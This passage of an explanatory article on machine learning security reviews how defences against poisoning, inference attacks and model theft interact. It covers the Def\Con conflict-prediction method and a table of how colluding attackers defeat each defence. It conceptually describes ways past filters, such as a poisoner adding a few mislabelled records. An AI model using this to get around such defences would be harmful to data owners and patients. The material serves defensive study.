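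Duddu, Zhang and Asokan reviewed other side effects of defences. Adversarial training and differential privacy can both widen the gaps between demographic groups, and filters can mistake records from minorities for poison and delete them. In the collusion framework, one way poisoners help attribute inference is by sharpening the differences between subgroups, and the company may do this itself by using these defences. Differential privacy would still limit what the model reveals about any one record, but adversarial training would not.

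Defences against other attacks can also weaken the company's protection against model theft. Some owners watermark a model by planting a harmless backdoor, which a thief's copy may inherit. Adversarial training, which defends against evasion, and differential privacy both tend to suppress backdoors, so they can help a thief by erasing this evidence.

#### Predicting which defences work together

Testing every combination of defences would take a lot of training. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan developed a method called Def\Con that predicts conflicts without any:

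1. If both defences act at the same stage, such as during training, they conflict if the one applied later changes the whole model or dataset, because it may undo the earlier one.
2. If they act at different stages, check whether the earlier defence relies on a weakness, as a watermark relies on a backdoor.
3. If the later defence removes that weakness, they conflict. Otherwise, they should work together.

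Def\Con was right about seven of eight combinations of defences from earlier research. It wrongly predicted that differential privacy would erase a watermark in the training data, which survived because it looked enough like ordinary data. A simpler rule, which allows any two defences that act at different stages, was right four times.

The researchers had refined Def\Con using earlier research, so their 30 new combinations are a fairer test. On those, they report a balanced accuracy of 86% for Def\Con, compared with 36% for the simpler rule. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on compatible and conflicting pairs, so giving the same answer every time would score 50%.

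The evaluation left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training, because Def\Con classifies all such pairs as conflicting. One of these pairs is differential privacy and a fairness constraint, which a company worried about both membership and attribute inference might well want to combine. Other researchers have designed training methods that combine the two, but Def\Con covers only defences that a company can use without modification. It also does not account for any further loss in the model's ordinary accuracy.

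None of these tests involved colluding attackers. The researchers checked that each defence still worked against the attack it was designed to stop. In one compatible pair of defences, further training on clean data still removed a backdoor from the clothing classifier, and the owner could still recognise a stolen copy. The researchers did not test whether the owner could recognise a copy stolen with a poisoner's help.

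Two defences could pass this kind of test and still fail against a pair of colluding attackers. A filter might catch most poisoned records, and returning only labels might stop most clients working alone. But a poisoner who adds just one or two mislabelled records could get past the filter and make the labels informative to a colluding client.

### The defences compared

In the table below, "one attacker" means that researchers tested a single attacker who did the work of both partners.

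| Defence | Attackers it assumes | Collusion that defeats it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison filter | A poisoner whose records stand out | A clinic that adds one or two mislabelled copies for a client | Strong for the poisoning (one attacker); nobody tested it against this filter |
| Label-only answers | A client with no influence over training | A clinic that adjusts its poison to each target | Strong for images (one attacker) |
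| Fairness constraint | A client who exploits differences between large groups | A clinic that poisons one person's record, or a client with white-box access | Reasoning only |
| Secure multiparty computation | Hospitals that try to read one another's records | A hospital that poisons its own data and a client who queries the model | Follows from the definition; tests of the poisoning (one attacker) |
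| Differential privacy with a small ε | Anyone, with any knowledge of the other records | Clients who combine models trained on the same patient, or a dishonest trainer | Proof |
| Near-duplicates | A client looking for one exact record | A client who looks for the near-duplicates instead | One paper, on a small number of images |
| Krum, median or trimmed mean | A limited number of dishonest clinics | More clinics than the limit, or fewer that send plausible false updates | Proofs and experiments |
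| Secure aggregation | A server with a limited number of accomplices | A server with more accomplices, or with fake clinics | Proof, and a demonstrated attack |
| Query monitoring for each account | A client with one account | Many accounts that share the queries | Companies' reports of real campaigns |
| Fingerprinted copies | A limited number of copy-holders | A larger group that compares or merges its copies | Proofs, and tests with three colluders |
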